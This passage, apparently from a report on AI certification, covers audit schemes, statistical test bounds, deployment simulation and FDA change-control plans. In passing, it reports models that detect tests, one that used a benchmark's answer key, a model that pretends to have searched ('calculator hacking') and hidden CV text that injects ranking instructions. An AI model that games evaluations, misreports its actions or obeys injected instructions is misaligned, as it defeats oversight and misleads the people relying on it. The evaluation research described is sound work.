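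Rotating the evaluators every year or two would limit friendships between them and the company's staff, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works. An outsider could settle disputes about redaction. Without one, readers have only the company's assurance that the redacted passages contain trade secrets and not unfavorable findings.

A stronger body may come later. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

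Another proposal would require CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to evaluate models before release. Its evaluators could not block a model, and a company could release its model if they missed a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. If its staff could finish two evaluations a month and companies submitted five models, three would reach the public without a completed evaluation. A company could improve its chances of avoiding a completed evaluation by submitting at a busy time.

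### Private certificates and a city's bias audit

Private firms already sell certificates for AI *agents*, systems that take actions such as sending emails or approving refunds. The best-known scheme, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai says testers recheck the agents every quarter, which suits software that changes often much better than a certificate that nobody reviews for years.

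The AIUC-1 scheme is in use. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting software company, called itself the first agent-based platform for financial operations to qualify. Sensiba, an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become an accredited assessor (Sensiba, 2026). The accreditation apparently comes from AIUC itself, not from a national body. Companies announce their successes, but there appears to be no public figure for how many applicants fail.

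The link with insurance could make the certificate more reliable. Suppose an insurer charges €20,000 a year to cover a €1 million loss. Well-made agents cause such a loss in 1 per cent of years and badly made ones in 5 per cent. If only well-made agents get the certificate, the insurer expects to pay out €10,000 a year per policy and keep €10,000. If half the certified agents are badly made, it expects to pay out €30,000 and lose €10,000. The insurer therefore has a reason to want strict tests, much as a browser maker has a reason to reject false website certificates. The incentive disappears if the company that sells the certificates passes the losses on to somebody else.

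New York City has gone further with Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the Lyon software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women, the selection rates are 30 and 22.5 per cent, and the *impact ratio* for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75.

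The employer must publish this figure, but the law sets no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.75 satisfies it as well as 0.98 does. Applicants and lawyers may react to a bad number, which gives the audit some force. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and the law leaves employers considerable freedom to decide that a tool falls outside its definition.

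Some state legislators have proposed licensing private verifiers, similar to Utah's licensed authorities. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence could create strong demand for certification, but it would also give developers a strong reason to choose a lenient verifier. No state appears to be operating such a scheme.

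### Who wants the certificate and who pays

| Scheme | Who demands it | What it earns | Who pays the assessor | How the holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mainly corporate customers | An easier sale | The certified company | The certification body suspends or withdraws it |
| AI Act, self-declaration | EU law, from December 2027 | Access to the EU market | Nobody, as the maker assesses itself | Authorities order changes, withdrawal or recall |
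| AI Act, notified body | EU law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Access to the EU market | The maker | The notified body or the authorities act |
| White House accord | The White House, without legal force | A public promise kept | Apparently the AI company | There is no certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Corporate customers and perhaps insurers | An easier sale, perhaps insurance | The certified company | Presumably by failing a retest |
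| New York bias audit | City law | Permission to use the hiring tool | Usually the employer or the tool's maker | The audit goes out of date after a year |

When an outside assessor is involved, the assessed company or its customer seems to pay. None of these schemes combines random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and repeat measurements by someone else, which together made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Few schemes are both legally binding and assessed by outsiders. European law will impose strict rules on hiring software but lets the software's maker do the assessment. The companies with the most powerful models will have outside auditors, although no law requires this.

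### Is independent certification premature?

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that certification could solve Akerlof's lemons problem in the market for AI. Publishing more information would not be enough, because a company that describes its system's weaknesses helps competitors and lawyers, which puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that keep quiet. An independent certifier could examine the weaknesses in private and publish only its conclusion.

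In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with better AI practices are likely to be more successful financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small, and investors can agree with a statement without acting on it. Still, the results suggest that some relying parties would welcome outside help, a demand that Malta's certificate for blockchain software seems to have lacked.

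Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover real-world results, including benefits, and not just procedures or test scores. This would show whether a well-managed company also makes a good product, but gathering the evidence is slow. To show that the Lyon software improves hiring, someone would have to compare employees chosen with and without it after perhaps a year in the job. If the company replaces its model every three months, the evidence would be about software four versions old. Incident reports and complaints arrive faster, so a certifier could at least use those to decide whether a certificate should remain valid.

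The opposing argument is that nobody yet knows how to certify AI systems. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an advanced model. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and few such people are available. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Faveri and colleagues add that companies already face so many frameworks that they don't know which to follow or which auditors to hire. A weak certificate could do harm, because a customer or minister who sees it may stop asking questions.

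These objections are strongest against a certificate that declares a general-purpose model safe. The model's users are too varied and the tests too uncertain for a single verdict, and the AI Act sensibly does not require one. The objections are much weaker against an audit of whether test models can reach the internet, or a measurement of how hiring software treats women, because the auditor has a definite question and can get evidence that another auditor could check.

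Auditors learn their trade partly by auditing, so waiting for a mature science would also slow their training. Anthropic, Google and the other signatories could have their controls examined in 2027 and publish the methods, limits and unfavourable findings without issuing a certificate. Regulators would then see which findings a second team could reproduce before giving any certificate legal privileges. Utah's legislators granted such privileges before anyone had tried their system.

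## What a test certificate can show about an AI system

A test of the Lyon company's hiring software shows how it ranks the applications in the test, but an employer wants to know how it will rank the applications that arrive next month. Any certificate based on testing depends on inferring future rankings from test results, and even under ideal conditions that requires many trials.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

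Suppose the software occasionally misreads a CV and puts a well-qualified applicant at the bottom of the list. Let p be the probability that this happens to any one CV. If the tester picks CVs at random from those that employers will submit, and the results are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean record never proves that p is zero, but it makes a large p hard to believe. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

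p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. Software that fails on 1 CV in 10,000 would get through a test of only 3,000 trials without a failure about 74 per cent of the time.

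The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT use for new kinds of misbehaviour. With perfect detection, finding none would have put an upper limit of about 1 in 230,000 on the rate of any one kind. They assumed more cautiously that their audit would catch a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the limit to about 1 in 35,000.

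### Where the calculation breaks down

The bound applies only to the population the tester drew the CVs from. If all 30,000 came from French applicants, the software could still fail on one in fifty CVs translated from Portuguese. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a pilot with a digital receptionist at a financial institution, where high overall scores did not guarantee stable performance across the three languages. Testing each group separately solves this problem, but a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten groups takes 300,000 clean trials.

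Trials may also depend on one another. To save money, a tester might write 300 CVs and have a program produce 100 variants of each. If all the variants of a CV succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100. When the results are less closely correlated, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per CV and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m at 100 and ρ at only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 900. Failures can cluster in real use too, since one bad update could misrank every applicant on the same morning.

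Attackers choose their inputs deliberately rather than drawing them at random. A job applicant, for example, might hide text in a CV that instructs the model to rank that CV first. If this trick works for one wording in 100,000, a program that tries 100,000 random wordings has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and a clever search will do better. Once the wording is on the internet, the failure rate depends on how many applicants copy it. A certificate for resistance to attack should therefore state how skilled the testers were and how long they tried, much as the Common Criteria grade the search for weaknesses.

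A test loses its value if the questions and answers were in the model's training data, because a good score may then reflect memory. Keeping the test secret helps, but a model with internet access may still find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) mentions a model that found and used a benchmark's answer key. Some models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that all twelve models they examined could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

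### Tests compared with later use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well two kinds of test had predicted how ChatGPT models would behave after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

OpenAI's usual test, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real user messages that previously led a model to misbehave. The alternative, *deployment simulation*, starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. The researchers cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the bad replies in each category, and after release the same grader counts them in real conversations.

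In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about as often as guessing would, and simulation did so in 12. The four cases below include three in which the challenging prompts predicted the wrong direction. Rates in use and in simulation are per 100,000 replies.

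| New model | Type of content | In real use | In simulation | On challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

The extremism figures are the most worrying for a certifier. Both models scored perfectly on the challenging prompts, yet extremist content, though still very rare, became much more common in use.

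Simulation also has serious limits. Across the 20 categories of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors seem to have arisen because the test setup did not match the live service. The researchers also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the outcomes.

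An outside certifier would usually do worse than the developer, because the best test material is in the developer's private records. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 64 per cent of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. A certifier therefore needs access to records of real use. For hiring software, these could be employers' past applications, if privacy law allows their use.

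### Certified on paper

The first type of failure Cihon and colleagues describe is symbol-substance decoupling, in which a certified practice exists only on paper. They recommend that assessors return repeatedly and collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Published catalogues for assessing AI do not always require this.

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify a real system using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The system was the emotion-recognition software in *RIOT*, a film installation whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression. The software uses a small neural network to sort each webcam image into anger, fear, calm or surprise.

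The catalogue covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In each area that matters for the system, the assessor identifies the risks, sets criteria, lists the measures the developers took and judges whether they are enough. Autischer and colleagues examined reliability and fairness in detail. They concluded that the software's reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that its fairness could not, because the developers had defined no measure of fairness and had not analysed bias sufficiently.

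The catalogue made it hard to overlook anything important, but the work was slow and some questions were near-duplicates. The catalogue also asks only about documentation, not the code, so a company with excellent paperwork and faulty software might pass, although this trial can't show how often that would happen. The trial was unusually difficult because the development team had disbanded. The researchers had to assume which version of the model the installation used, and nobody could fix the gaps they found. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) points out that active developers can use such gaps as a list of repairs, though it too calls the process documentation-heavy.

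*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which testers ran an AI system in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised setting where companies test AI with officials before selling it. An Italian start-up submitted a chatbot that helps companies write privacy assessments in three languages. A standard set of attacks succeeded often enough to worry the developers, who added safeguards. The chatbot did better in a second run, but the paper gives no success rates for either run, so readers can't tell how much better. Technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently.

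Buscemi and colleagues identify a conflict of interest that remains even if testing is honest. A maker that influences which tests to run can make its system look good by leaving out the ones it would fail. The researchers' software records the choice of tests in the report, so an official can at least see what nobody tested.

### Real practice, disappointing result

Means-ends decoupling, the second failure in Cihon and colleagues' account, is harder to detect because everyone may have followed the rules. The chatbot's developers did add safeguards, but if they designed those safeguards around the attacks in the test, the second run mainly shows that those attacks now work less often. Testing with new attacks would give better evidence of security.

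Cihon and colleagues write that criteria can ignore local circumstances, forbid a better solution or push a problem somewhere else. Suppose a certificate for the Lyon software requires it to select women at a rate at least 80 per cent of that for men. The company could meet that requirement by adjusting the software in a way that happens to lower the scores of older applicants.

*AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study of almost 1,400 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers had validated nearly all of them only on accuracy or similar measures, not on whether patients did better. A program can identify a disease correctly and still not help anyone if doctors already knew about the disease or have no better treatment to offer.

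Some devices also turned out to be less accurate than expected. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 authorised devices. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that use quickly exposed faults the earlier checks had missed. Without a comparison with ordinary devices, these figures can't show that AI devices are unusually bad.

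### When the tested system changes

A firewall's certificate goes out of date when the maker patches the firewall. An AI system can change in more ways, some of them without a new version number.

Even if the American developer doesn't change the rented model, the Lyon company may change the instructions it gives the model. If the company adds "prefer candidates with continuous employment", the software will probably start marking down people who took parental leave. The company may also add a tool, such as web search. The software can then read applicants' social media pages, including any hidden instructions on them, and no test of the earlier version covered that.

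With three model versions, four sets of instructions and three optional tools, these choices allow 3 × 4 × 2³ = 96 configurations, and the 30,000 clean trials apply only to the one that the tester used. If people have to check the results at €2 per ranking, each full retest would cost €60,000. A useful certificate would therefore specify the model version, instructions, tools and settings, and list the changes that end its validity.

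In the ChatGPT data, Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model and in what users asked may each account for part of this. Whatever the cause, a test on release day would have become a worse guide to the model's behaviour within months.

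### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a way to avoid reviewing every update. A company that applies to sell an AI device can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency reviews along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company plans to make
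- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and how the company will reduce the risks

A company can release an update without another application if the change is in the plan and the company follows the protocol. If the updated software misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The plan has to be specific. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that it is not blanket permission for new uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

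The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but it does not specify how detailed the plan must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes.

Fibresolve, a program that analyses chest scans for a lung-scarring disease, shows how an American plan works. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original pass marks, and the data had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more from version 1.

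*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI system on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the others, compared with 86.6. These gains could be due to chance, but the data rule out a 10-point loss. Both versions found only 12 per cent of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, a weakness not visible in the overall figures.

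Comparing the update with the FDA-authorised version is sensible because, if a company compared each update only with the one before, five updates could each lose 3 points and still pass, leaving the device 15 points worse. Reusing the same patients is less reassuring. The developers did not train version 2 on them, but a company that tests many versions on the same 300 people and releases the ones that score well will gradually favour software that suits those patients. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

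Few companies use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. All the recommended elements were publicly reported for only 72 per cent of the plans.

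Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics counted 30 of 295 in 2025. That makes 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the counts must use different records or definitions. In every count, most devices have no plan.

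Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Some companies may not intend to make major changes, and others may not know far enough ahead what they will want to change. No study yet appears to have examined whether devices with plans are safer after updates than devices without them.

### A property, a process or a whole system

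A certifier could test one narrow property of the Lyon software, such as whether swapping a man's name for a woman's changes an applicant's rank. The test gives a definite answer and is easy to rerun after each update, so the certificate will probably remain accurate for the software in use. But the certificate may achieve little, because software can treat men and women identically and still choose people who do the job badly.

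Certifying the company's development process makes most sense when the product changes every month, because no test today can cover next year's model, but a team that checks each release properly will probably keep doing so. For a similar reason, Cihon and colleagues favour criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, alongside technical criteria that experts update. A process certificate is vulnerable to both kinds of decoupling, since staff may ignore the written procedure or follow it and still produce bad software. An auditor can reduce the first risk by picking a recent release at random, asking for the failed tests as well as the passes, and rerunning a few of them.

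An employer, however, buys a whole system rather than a single property or process. When someone unfairly loses out on a job, the cause is the combination of the model, the instructions, the tools and the recruiter's habits, which only an assessment of the whole system can examine. Cihon and colleagues rate outside certification of AI systems as "medium" at delivering the intended result. Their table gives a rating of "high" for whether certified systems meet the criteria, but their text gives "medium". These ratings are judgements from a 2021 review of seven programmes and proposals, so neither should carry much weight.

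Whole-system certification needs a defined use, a representative sample of cases and some control over changes. Fibresolve had all three, and the Lyon software could too, because employers keep past applications and the company can freeze its instructions between tests. But only the developer of the underlying American model has a good sample of how people use it, and any new customer may use it for something outside that sample. A certifier can test narrow properties of that model and inspect the developer's process, but has no sound basis for stating a failure rate across all its uses.
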